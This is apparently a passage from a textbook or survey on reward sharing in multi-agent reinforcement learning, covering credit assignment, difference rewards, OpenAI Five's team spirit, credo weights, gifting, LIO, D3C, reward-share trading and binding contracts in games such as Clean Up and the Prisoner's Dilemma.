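Suppose an agent under equal exchange tries a new route through the orchard and collects more apples. Its new reward contains only a fraction $s$ of the improvement, mixed with the ups and downs of everyone else's harvest. If the others' rewards vary independently of each other and of the agent's actions, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, then their weighted sum has a standard deviation of $(1-s)\sigma/\sqrt{n-1}$. For an improvement of size $\sigma$ in the agent's own reward, the ratio of signal to noise is

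$$\frac{s\,\sigma}{(1-s)\,\sigma/\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{s\sqrt{n-1}}{1-s}$$

With seven agents, this ratio is 1.0 at an own share of 0.29 and 0.41 under a team reward. Averaging over repeated trials reduces noise only by a factor of the square root of the number of trials, so an agent with a team reward needs about six times as many trials to see the same improvement equally clearly. This may partly explain why agents trained at the self-interest level did better than those with a team reward in Willis and colleagues' experiments.

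The calculation assumes that an agent's actions affect only its own reward, which is false for some of the most important actions. Cleaning the river in Clean Up earns the cleaner nothing, so a selfish agent gets no signal that cleaning is useful. If cleaning raises each of six other agents' rewards by $\sigma$, and variation in the cleaner's own reward also counts as noise, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0 for a selfish agent to 1.7 at an own share of 0.29 and 2.3 under a team reward. More sharing therefore makes it harder to learn to harvest well but easier to learn to clean.

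The others' rewards may not be independent of each other either. If they all rise and fall together, they don't average out, and the ratio for the agent's own harvest drops to $s/(1-s)$, or 0.17 for seven agents with a team reward. But only unexpected variation matters, because the advantage compares an outcome with what the agent expected. An agent that can see that the orchard is full already expects everyone to do well.

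### Lazy agents

An agent trained on a team reward can also learn to do nothing. Suppose a skilled agent collects 10 apples when its partner, a beginner, stands still. When the beginner tries to help, it collects 1 apple but gets in the way, so the skilled agent collects only 7. The team's total falls from 10 to 8, so a beginner rewarded for the total learns to stand still. With practice it might have collected 8 apples without getting in the way, for a total of 18, but it stops practising before it gets that good.

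Researchers call an agent lazy when it doesn't contribute, even though it would be better off if it learned to. This differs from free-riding, in which an agent gains by leaving the work to others. Not every idle agent is lazy in this sense, since some tasks go best when a few agents stay out of the way.

Keeping more of its own reward would encourage the beginner to practise. Under equal exchange, trying to help changes its reward by $s - 3(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of its own reward that it keeps. This change is positive if $s$ is above 0.75. Once the beginner is skilled, it no longer needs this protection, so there is a case for starting with little sharing and increasing it later.

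### Difference rewards

A designer can try to calculate what each agent contributed instead of adjusting how much agents share. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied large groups of learning agents at NASA around 2000, set two requirements for a private reward. First, whenever an agent raises its private reward by changing its action, the group's result should rise too. Second, the private reward should respond mainly to the agent's own actions. A team reward meets the first requirement perfectly but does worse on the second as the group grows. In a social dilemma, an agent's own reward fails the first requirement.

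One reward that meets the first requirement exactly, and usually does much better than a team reward on the second, starts from the group's result $G$. Subtracting something that the agent can't influence leaves its incentives as they were. The best thing to subtract is whatever the others would have achieved anyway, which gives the difference reward:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and the second term is the group's result without agent $i$. If the agent switches to another action $a_i'$, the second term cancels:

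$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The agent's private gain therefore always equals the group's gain. In the previous section's terms, difference rewards turn the task into a potential game, with the group's result as the potential.

Suppose three agents have to watch several sites, and the group's result is the number of sites with at least one agent. Two agents are at site A and one is at site B.

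| Agent | Site | Team reward | Sites covered without this agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every agent receives the team reward of 2, although either agent at A could leave without lowering it. If there is an empty site C, an agent that moves there from A raises its difference reward from 0 to 1. But both agents at A have the same reason to move, and if they move to C at the same time, A is left empty and the group still covers only two sites, so difference rewards don't solve the coordination problem.

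They also don't add up to the group's result. In the example, they sum to 1 even though the group covers two sites, because agents 1 and 2 each look unnecessary while the other is there. This is harmless in a training signal, but it would be odd if they were used to set people's pay.

The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the agent. That is easy to calculate for a count of sites. In Clean Up, it would mean replaying the episode without one cleaner, and the other agents might behave differently once the river got dirtier. Some learning algorithms instead estimate what would have happened. For instance, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) trains a network to predict the team's return and compares the action an agent took with the others it could have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. The same difficulty arises when a team of language models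 produces a single answer.

Agents can also learn which private rewards lead to good team results. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues separate two purposes that a reward normally serves at once, evaluating behaviour and guiding it. The team reward is still the measure of success, but each agent adjusts a private guidance reward and uses it to plan its actions. In one of their games, one agent should gather food while the other keeps repairing a shelter that breaks down with probability 0.3 per step. Pairs with separately learned rewards did better than pairs guided by the team reward, even when learning the rewards used up some of their planning time. They also specialised better than pairs that had to use the same learned reward.

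Private guidance would bring no such benefit if agents could plan perfectly and knew what their partners would do. Liu and colleagues criticise Wolpert and Tumer's approach for ignoring the limits on how well agents can plan and predict their partners' actions. In Liu and colleagues' approach, the best guidance reward depends on the agent as well as the task.

### Raising team spirit in OpenAI Five

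The best-known system to increase reward sharing during training is OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base in a match that takes about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Copies of one neural network controlled all five heroes. The reward counted winning and events along the way, such as gathering resources or losing a hero, minus whatever the opposing team earned.

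Team spirit, which runs from 0 for individual rewards to 1 for a team reward, determined how much of these rewards the heroes shared. Converting the values used in training to own shares, and applying the signal-to-noise formula for five agents, gives:

| Team spirit | Own share | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

A low team spirit gives a hero a clear signal while it learns to fight and gather gold. Raising the value later gives it more reason to make sacrifices for the team. In the original ten-month run, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0. In a second run, called Rerun, it stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. The researchers had planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun reached the original system's level of skill first. At 0.8 a hero still gives its own reward more than twice the weight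 of any teammate's, so full sharing wasn't necessary to play at that level.

We can't tell from the schedules alone how much the gradual increase helped, because the heroes would have improved with more training anyway. Berner and colleagues chose their settings without testing each one separately at full scale, and they describe Rerun's schedule as far from optimised.

### Small teams within a larger group

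Sharing with fewer agents also reduces the noise. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) tested this in Clean Up by training six agents as one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two or six individuals. Teammates split their rewards equally and received nothing from other teams. Over eight runs of each arrangement, the six agents earned more in total when split into two or three teams than as a single team, and they earned little as individuals.

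The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In most runs with a single team, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. When the six agents were split into smaller teams, usually two cleaned and four picked, which produced more. With three teams of two, both members of one team picked apples while the other two teams each supplied a cleaner, so rewards were less equal than with two teams of three.

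Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then combined these levels of sharing by giving each agent a credo, with weights for its own reward ($\psi$), its team's average ($\phi$) and everyone's average ($\omega$) that sum to 1:

$$R_i^{\text{credo}} = \psi R_i + \phi \bar{R}_{\text{team}} + \omega \bar{R}$$

In Clean Up, the researchers kept three teams of two and tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, running each eight times. Each average includes the agent's own reward, so the table also shows the weights that four of the combinations put on individual agents' rewards.

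| Self, team, everyone | Own reward | Teammate's | Each other agent's | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 306 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 250 |

Adding a little self-interest to full sharing raised the average reward by 33%. Four combinations that put most of the weight on the team reward, including one that put all of it there, also beat full sharing by at least 30%. In the best combination without a separate team reward, an agent values its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's. This ratio is close to two, the lower end of Willis and colleagues' estimate for seven agents in Clean Up.

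The fully sharing agents again tended to settle on four cleaners and two pickers. They had identical interests and would all have earned more with two cleaners, so the problem lay in how they learned. Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment is the cause. The cleaners already received a good share of the apples collected by two busy pickers, and picking one more apple added only a sixth of its value to an agent's reward. When each agent put a small weight on its own reward, the same apple was worth twice as much to the agent that picked it.

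When the team's reward had a high weight, two of the three pairs usually split into a cleaner and a picker. When the weight on self-interest rose to 0.4, only one pair did so reliably. A cleaner in another pair kept leaving the river to pick apples, and there was too little cleaning to support the four main pickers. Choosing the best combinations from the 21 tested makes them look somewhat better than they are, but neighbouring combinations also did well, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

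In the same researchers' 2022 experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 agents in teams of equal size were paired at random and could see only their partner's team. An agent that cooperated lost 1 and gave its partner 2, 5 or 10. With five teams and a benefit of 2, agents cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else. With a benefit of 5, they surprisingly learned to cooperate with other teams as well, although this lowered their own team's reward.

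Radke and colleagues saw this again with 25 agents in 2023. They suggest that sharing makes rewards less variable and that meetings with teammates strongly reinforce cooperation. In a team of six, an agent that cooperates with an outsider loses only a sixth of a point from its shared reward, while its teammates' games can change that reward by much more. This noise may also have hidden the reason to defect, in which case better learners would cooperate less with other teams.

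### Why teams can be too small or too large

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains these results with two theorems. The first uses a simple world with two places. Visiting one switches on a reward, and visiting the other collects it. A lone agent gets nothing when it visits the switch, and has to work out that the visit made the later reward possible. If the agent has teammates, one of them may be collecting the reward just as it visits the switch, so it receives a share immediately. The more teammates it has, the more likely this is. Cleaning the river has the same structure.

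According to the second theorem, the information that the averaged team reward carries about the agents' behaviour falls to zero as the team grows, because one agent's actions hardly change the average of very many rewards. Multiplying the reward by the team size would not help, since it would enlarge the noise from teammates as much as the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for a team of $n$ agents, whether they receive the sum or the average.

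Together, the theorems suggest that teams learn best at an intermediate size, but they don't specify it. The researchers looked for it by training single teams of different sizes. In a slightly larger version of the two-place world, a lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%. Bigger teams earned a smaller share than the team of two because too many members visited the switch and too few collected. In Neural MMO, a survival game in which agents needed both food and water, teams of two to four did best, and a lone agent failed to learn that it needed both.

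In Clean Up, teams of two and four had the highest average reward. In a team of four, the two cleaners each took a different part of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch. This comparison is less convincing than the one from 2022 because the larger teams had to share the same orchard among more agents, so their average reward could have fallen even with perfect coordination. The 2022 experiments always used six agents and changed only how they shared rewards.

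### Learning from two objectives separately

All these methods end up giving an agent one number per step. An alternative is to keep the individual and team objectives apart, work out which change of policy would improve each, and combine the two changes. (The direction in which a small change to the network's weights improves an objective fastest is called its gradient.)

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (2020), Sheikh and Bölöni simulated four bodyguards escorting a VIP through a crowd of ten bystanders. The team loses reward when bystanders threaten the VIP, and each bodyguard loses reward for standing too close or too far away. When they combined these into one reward, learning tended to swing between the two goals. They therefore trained two critics, which are networks that predict future reward. One predicts the team's reward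 from everyone's observations and actions, and the other predicts a bodyguard's individual reward from its own. Each bodyguard updates its policy with the sum of the gradients from the two critics. Sheikh and Bölöni report better and more stable results than with a single critic for the combined reward.

If both critics were perfect, this would make no difference, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The benefit comes from giving each critic an easier prediction to learn. The critic for individual reward, for example, doesn't need information about what the other three bodyguards are doing. But adding the gradients doesn't resolve conflicts between the objectives.

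Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, propose a more complicated combination called altruistic gradient adjustment. In their formula, which describes what to subtract from the policy's weights in order to reduce a loss (the negative of reward), $\xi_c$ is the gradient of the group's loss and $\xi$ is made up of each agent's gradient of its own:

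$$\tilde{\xi} = \xi_c + \lambda\,(\xi + H_c^{\top}\xi_c)$$

The matrix $H_c$ describes how the group's gradient changes as the policies change. The algorithm uses the term containing $H_c$ to determine whether the policies are near a stable solution, to which they would return after a small disturbance, or an unstable one, from which they would move away. It then chooses the sign of $\lambda$ to pull the policies toward stable solutions for the group and push them away from unstable ones. When $\lambda$ is negative, the individual term works against the agents' own interests, so the method prioritizes the group's objective.

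In a two-player public goods game with a best possible total of 3, this method averaged 2.90 over 50 runs. Following the group's gradient alone gave 2.81, and following individual gradients gave 2.32. Each step took 2.7 times as long as in ordinary learning, but the method needed fewer than half as many steps as following the group's gradient. It still took slightly longer overall, at 1,035 milliseconds compared with 910.

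In Clean Up with five agents, the method earned about 56% more than the next best one. It also did best in a StarCraft II battle with ten units against eleven, where each unit earned reward for the damage it did itself and lost some if it died. The trained units won 92.6% of these battles.

These comparisons used only three random seeds, and Li and colleagues chose the size of $\lambda$ on the same games. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, they also added a fairness term to the group's objective. Some of the advantage over ordinary team learning may come from that term, but it isn't the whole explanation, because another gradient method that also used it did worse.

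Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object that this approach never checks whether the two objectives conflict. Their own method does so at every update. If $g_{\text{ind}}$ is the gradient of the agent's return and $g_{\text{col}}$ that of the group's average return, the objectives conflict when the product $g_{\text{ind}} \cdot g_{\text{col}}$ is negative, meaning that a small step to improve one would worsen the other. Without a conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum. With one, it follows the gradient of whichever objective currently has the lower value, after removing the part that would harm the other:

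$$\tilde{g}_{\text{ind}} = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{g_{\text{ind}} \cdot g_{\text{col}}}{\lVert g_{\text{col}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{col}}$$

This version applies to an agent that earns less than the group's average. For an agent that earns more, the two gradients swap places. In this example, the policy has only two parameters, the individual gradient is (1, 0), and the group gradient is (−2, 1). The last two columns show the effect of each possible update per unit of step size.

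| Update | Direction | Agent's return | Group's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual gradient | (1, 0) | +1 | −2 |
| Group's gradient | (−2, 1) | −2 | +5 |
| Sum of both | (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 |
| Adjusted individual gradient | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 | 0 |
| Adjusted group's gradient | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

Adding the gradients would help the group at the agent's expense. The adjusted updates improve the group's return more slowly, but Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough adjusted step lowers neither the group's return nor the agent's. They also prove that the gap between an agent's return and the group's average eventually closes, provided that conflicts keep occurring while there is a gap and the step sizes shrink suitably.

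The first guarantee covers only an agent's own update. When everyone is learning, a neighbour's update may still lower the agent's return, because the neighbour protects only its own return and the group's average. The second guarantee rules out some efficient arrangements. An agent that cleans the river full-time never eats an apple, so equal returns require agents to take turns even if specialists would produce more. Kim and Sycara accept this because they judge fairness by the rewards from the task and don't count shares passed by others. In tests on Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a coin-collecting game, they report that their method earned higher total rewards than the methods they compared it with and preserved fairness.

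### Gifts that nobody sees

Standard methods for assigning credit can fail even in very small tasks. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards designed such a task, in which agents help each other without being seen. Two agents on a small grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1.0 if both doors open, so the first agent to find the key should use it and drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there. The researchers call the task Manitokan, after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

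An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it and may earn 1.0, so there is no conflict of interest. The task is hard because the reward arrives later, and only if the other agent has already learned to find the key and use it. An agent that drops the key too early also loses the reward for its own door. Its first attempts can therefore easily teach it not to drop the key.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms in ten runs each. The algorithms included COMA, three methods that learn to divide a predicted team value among the agents, and a version of PPO with a shared critic. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Agents trained with COMA and the three value-dividing methods almost stopped dropping the key and often failed to open even one door. PPO agents still learned to open their own doors but seldom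 passed on the key. Showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem.

Simple policy-gradient agents, each learning independently, did better when they were shown their own previous action. They could then remember having dropped the key when the larger reward arrived, and they opened both doors far more often than random agents. The more elaborate multi-agent methods still failed with the same information. Results for the successful agents varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a term to the update that accounts for how the larger reward depends on the other agent's changing policy. An agent can estimate this term without seeing the other's policy, provided it can tell its individual reward from the shared one.

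## Agents that set, trade or contract over their reward shares

In the schemes so far, a designer decides how much reward each agent shares. Agents with different owners have no common designer, so they would have to share voluntarily. A selfish agent can have good reason to do so. Suppose that before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), each player can bind itself to give the other 45% of its payoff. The table shows the players' final payoffs, with player 1's first.

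| Player 1, player 2 | Neither shares | Only player 1 shares | Both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.65, 4.35 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 2.25, 2.75 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.75, 2.25 | 2.75, 2.25 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0.55, 1.45 | 1, 1 |

If only player 1 shares, it still does best to defect. But player 2 now does best to cooperate, because its 45% share of player 1's reward of 5 is 2.25, more than the 1.45 it would get by defecting. Player 1 keeps 2.75, so both get more than the 1 each they would get without sharing. If both share, each keeps 55% of its own reward, which is below this game's self-interest level of 60%, so both cooperate and get 3 each.

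Player 1 therefore gains by sharing, whether or not player 2 does. It gets 2.75 instead of 1 if player 2 doesn't share, and 3 instead of 2.25 if player 2 does. But this works only if the commitment is binding and player 2 knows about it before acting. Once the round is over, player 1 would rather keep its 5 than give away 2.25. If player 2 expects player 1 to break its promise, player 2 will defect, and both will get 1.

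The result also depends on the players having to choose between 45% and nothing. If selfish players could choose the percentages, they would compete over those too. If player 1 alone could commit to any percentage, it would do better to hand over 26%. Player 2 would still cooperate, for a payoff of 1.30, and player 1 would keep 3.70, which is more than it gets from mutual cooperation. If player 2 has already committed to 45%, player 1 can reduce its own transfer to 37% without ending mutual cooperation, and get 3.24 to player 2's 2.76.

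### Gifts and learned incentives

The simplest way to let agents share reward is to give them an extra action that passes it to others. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten agents in Commons Harvest. An agent could fire a beam that divided a gift of 1 equally among the other agents within range. It learned when to do this from its own total reward, including gifts. It observed only the area in front of it, and all other agents looked alike to it.

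Lupu and Precup compared three rules for letting agents give each other reward. Under the first, the giver lost as much reward as it gave. Under the second, each agent had a budget of 40 per episode that it could give away but not keep. Under the third, the budget started at zero and grew by 1 for every two apples the agent collected.

Groups with either kind of budget stripped the apple patches from about episode 1,500 to 3,500, just like groups that couldn't give. Groups whose members gave gifts out of their own rewards avoided this and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

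Generosity explains only part of the difference. During training, the agents sometimes had to act at random, so they sometimes gave gifts by accident and lost reward. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to avoid this by firing their other beam, which temporarily removes a player, at anyone in range. By the time apples became scarce, the agents could already aim well enough to limit the number of harvesters. Lupu and Precup also found some evidence that gifts had encouraged restraint. With both beams switched off, agents that had trained with costly gifts took longer to become greedy, although they eventually did.

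Gifts almost disappeared under all three rules. An agent does better by accepting other agents' gifts and spending its own time collecting apples. It could in principle give only to agents that give back, but these agents couldn't tell one another apart.

An agent that would benefit from giving rewards to others may still fail to learn to do so. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so it counts the reward the giver gives up but not the benefit that arrives in later episodes.

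Their method, LIO (for "learning to incentivize others"), therefore gives each agent a second neural network, an incentive function, and trains it separately from the policy. The incentive function takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and assigns each of the others a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. After an episode, the recipients update their policies on their own rewards plus these incentives. All the agents then play another episode with the new policies, and each giver adjusts its incentive function according to

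$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat{\theta}_j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat{\theta}_j} J_i$$

Here $\eta_i$ stands for the weights of agent $i$'s incentive function, $\hat{\theta}_j$ for the weights of agent $j$'s policy after its update, and $J_i$ for agent $i$'s return from the environment in the new episode. The first factor measures how the incentives changed the recipient's policy, and the second measures how that change affected the giver's return. A separate penalty discourages the giver from handing out more reward than necessary.

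In LIO's basic form, each agent must know the other agents' policies and how they learn. In a decentralized version, each agent estimates those policies from the others' behaviour, but it still needs to know what they observe and what rewards they receive.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the method can work. Yang and colleagues use payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, so a player always gains 1 by defecting and 2 if its partner cooperates. It can therefore offer its partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate and still benefit. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) proves in an appendix that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in this game. The proof assumes exact gradients and ignores what an agent gives up by rewarding the other.

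In experiments, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of −2. In Escape Room, the game with the lever and the door, their totals approached the maximum of 9 for two agents and 8 for three, whereas ordinary policy-gradient agents finished below zero. Agents with a plain gift action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely across the 20 runs. In a small two-agent version of Clean Up, one agent learned to clean, and the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Late in training, the harvester also began to reward the cleaner for firing the cleaning beam and missing.

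LIO works less well as a model of agents voluntarily giving up their own reward. The penalty for giving has a weight of only 0.001 or 0.0001, so an incentive of 2 adds 2 to the reward the recipient learns from but lowers the giver's objective by at most 0.002. A larger weight reduced the incentives to zero before either agent could learn what they were useful for.

The method can also help one agent exploit another. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Their combined payoff was about −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection. In the original payoffs, the LIO agent got 0 and its partner got −3, the lowest payoff in the game. If the incentives had been real money, a payment of slightly more than 1 would have left the partner about as well off as under mutual defection.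 LIO's recipients cannot refuse an incentive, so they cannot hold out for a larger one.

### Shares that change during training

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) object that LIO and similar methods leave the source of the extra reward unexplained. In their method, each agent decides how to divide its own reward among all the agents, including itself. The fractions add up to 1, so sharing doesn't change the total reward.

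Each agent starts by keeping 99% and then changes its shares by a rule based on the price of anarchy. Calculating a game's real price of anarchy is rarely possible. Gemp and colleagues instead derive an upper limit on the inefficiency that can arise between one learning step and the next. They work with losses instead of rewards. If $f_i$ is agent $i$'s loss after sharing, its part of the limit is

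$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t \,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{f_i}\left(\frac{df_i}{dt} + \frac{\lVert \nabla_i f_i \rVert^2}{\bar{\mu}}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the size of the learning step, $\nabla_i f_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the agent's own policy, and $\bar{\mu}$ is a constant set by the designer. When $\bar{\mu} = 1$, the sum in the inner brackets would be zero if agent $i$ were the only one learning, because its loss would fall at the rate $\lVert \nabla_i f_i \rVert^2$. A positive sum in this case means that the other agents' learning is making agent $i$ worse off, so agent $i$ changes how it shares its reward to give them a reason to learn something else.

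Agents in complicated games can't calculate this directly, so they experiment. An agent makes a small random change to its shares, trains with them for a while and checks its return. If the return has fallen, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them as they are. Gemp and colleagues compare this with win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The only information an agent needs from the others is the rewards they announce at each step.

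One test of D3C uses a road network in which four drivers each take 65 minutes to get to work. If a fast link is added, each driver gains by using it whatever the others do, but when all four use it, they each take 80 minutes. Selfish learners settled on 80 minutes, while agents using D3C came close to the best average time.

In Clean Up with five agents, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. Agents with a team reward always split into three harvesters and two cleaners, and the cleaners ate no apples. Under D3C, the agents took turns, and all collected some apples. Learning was less steady in a coin-collecting game, where agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a time, and then cooperated again.

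The agents share because their designer built the rule into them. An owner could instead have its agent keep all of its own reward and still benefit if the others shared. Gemp and colleagues don't try to rule out every problem of this kind, and they cite a theorem from economics to explain why. As they describe it, no scheme can at once guarantee the best total reward, balance its budget, make everyone want to take part and leave nobody with a reason to deviate. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget.

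Agents might also lie about their rewards. When agents hand over something of value, they gain by under-reporting. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma share 45% and cooperate, a player that earns 3 but reports nothing ends up with 4.35, and its honest partner gets 1.65. When reports only influence what other agents learn, agents gain by exaggerating instead. Suppose two agents each have an own share of 0.75, and agent 1 reports ten times its real reward. Agent 2 then learns from $0.75R_2 + 2.5R_1$, so it would give up 3 units of its own reward to bring agent 1 a single unit.

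Agents can also choose different shares at every step. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces LToS, a method for networks of agents that mainly affect their neighbours, such as traffic lights. Each agent has two policies. The upper policy uses the agent's current observation to set the fractions of its reward to keep and to send to each neighbour. The lower policy uses the same observation, along with the fractions its neighbours have chosen to send, to select an action. The two policies learn alternately.

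The lower policy is trained to maximise the agent's reward after sharing, while the upper policy is trained to maximise the total reward of the whole network. Sharing leaves this total unchanged, which Yi and colleagues use to prove that the upper policies can learn from the same predictions of future reward as the lower ones. They approximate the best joint choice of fractions so that each agent can choose its own separately.

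LToS reportedly outperformed existing methods in two grid games and a traffic simulation. One of the games is a corridor in which two agents can race for a nearby goal or each walk to a more distant one. Selfish learners race, even though only one can win and each therefore expects a reward of about 0.5, while walking would bring both nearly 1. The success of LToS shows that agents working for the group can find useful shares using mostly local information. It doesn't show that selfish agents would choose to share, since the upper policies already work for the group.

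In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025), each agent adjusts its credo, the weights it places on its own reward, its team's and everyone's. A second learner inside each agent chooses a new credo every 96 episodes. This learner is trained on the agent's average reward after sharing, so it optimizes for the agent's own benefit.

The agents contribute part of their rewards to a common pot for their team and another for the whole group. An agent's share of each pot is proportional to the percentage of its reward that it contributed, regardless of the amount. An agent that contributes 0% gets nothing back. A full-time cleaner with no apples can contribute 100% without giving anything up and still receive a full share. A successful harvester, however, has an incentive to withdraw. If one agent collects 10 apples while the other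 cleans, each gets 5 when both contribute everything, but the harvester keeps all 10 if it withdraws. Withdrawing hurts the harvester only if the cleaner then stops cleaning, and the 96 episodes between changes may be long enough for this loss to show.

Tilbury and Radke tested six agents in Clean Up, in three teams of two. Groups that started with full sharing and adjusted their credos earned 34.2% more than groups that kept full sharing throughout. They earned slightly less than groups that always shared only within teams, but divided the reward more equally. The agents ended up with different credos from one another. When the researchers gave these credos to new agents and kept them fixed, the new groups earned slightly more than under any other arrangement tested, and divided the reward much more equally than under team sharing. This may be because good behaviour is easier to learn when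 the reward isn't changing at the same time.

### Trading shares

Agents in these schemes decide separately how much of their reward to give away. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Schmid, Kölle and Matheis had agents exchange shares in each other's rewards, like shareholders of two companies, whenever both chose to. They compared several rules in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where mutual cooperation brings a total of −2 per round and mutual defection −4.

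| Rule | Total reward per round |
|---|---|
| Each agent keeps its own reward | −4 |
| The agents always split their rewards equally | −2 |
| In each round, they split equally if both choose to | −4 |
| They trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| They trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

The difference between the third rule and the last two is surprising, because sharing and trading both require the agents' consent. Under the third rule, an agent chooses whether to share and whether to cooperate at the same time, and the choice to share lasts for one round. The agent gains nothing by offering to share, because its partner can't respond until the next round. A trade remains in force until both agents agree to reverse it, so an agent that has sold half of its reward can't take it back just before defecting. This kind of commitment made sharing worthwhile in the opening example.

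When the agents traded reward shares in blocks of 10%, they ended up holding about 40% of their own rewards and 60% of their partner's. For these payoffs, cooperation becomes the better choice once each agent keeps less than two-thirds of its own rewards, so they traded far more than necessary. With blocks of 50%, the agents learned slowly and at first moved towards mutual defection.

A trade also needs a price. All the payoffs in this game are zero or negative, so an agent would not accept part of its partner's reward even for free. Schmid and colleagues imagine a neutral broker that sets prices to make trading acceptable, but in the experiments the agents swapped equal percentages. This works when the agents are alike, but an agent that earned ten times as much as its partner would have little reason to swap equal percentages.

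In Clean Up, the agents chose their shares once, at the start of each episode. Each named the percentage it wanted to keep, and the highest number applied to everyone. With two agents, one learned to clean and the other to harvest, and they collected about 11 apples in total. With three agents on a larger map, one again learned to clean, but the total was only about 7, and the shares fluctuated without settling.

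Using the highest number protects agents that offer to share more, because no agent gives away more than the others do. If one agent offers to keep only 40% and another offers to keep everything, neither shares. Schmid and colleagues also tried a common pool that each of the three agents could choose to join. Those that joined divided their rewards equally. An agent outside the pool could keep all its apples and still benefit from a clean river, and none of the agents learned to clean.

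The researchers also tested LIO in these games. With two agents, one specialised in cleaning and the other in harvesting, as in the original results, but with three agents, none specialised in cleaning. Yang and colleagues had reported good results for LIO with up to five agents in Escape Room, so the failure may come from the harder game or from the settings. Either way, success with two agents in Clean Up is weak evidence that LIO works in larger groups.

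### Binding contracts

Agents can also agree to transfer reward to each other when particular events occur, instead of sharing everything they earn. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) added such contracts to Markov games. The agents can choose to accept a contract before play starts. They then act selfishly, but the agreed transfers are binding.

Their main theorem is that, in games where every agent sees the whole state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible social welfare if the range of possible contracts is wide enough. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's plan would still be its best choice at any later point in the game, so no agent relies on threats it wouldn't carry out. They also trained agents with contracts in small matrix games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources,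 and report that these agents learned socially optimal behaviour.

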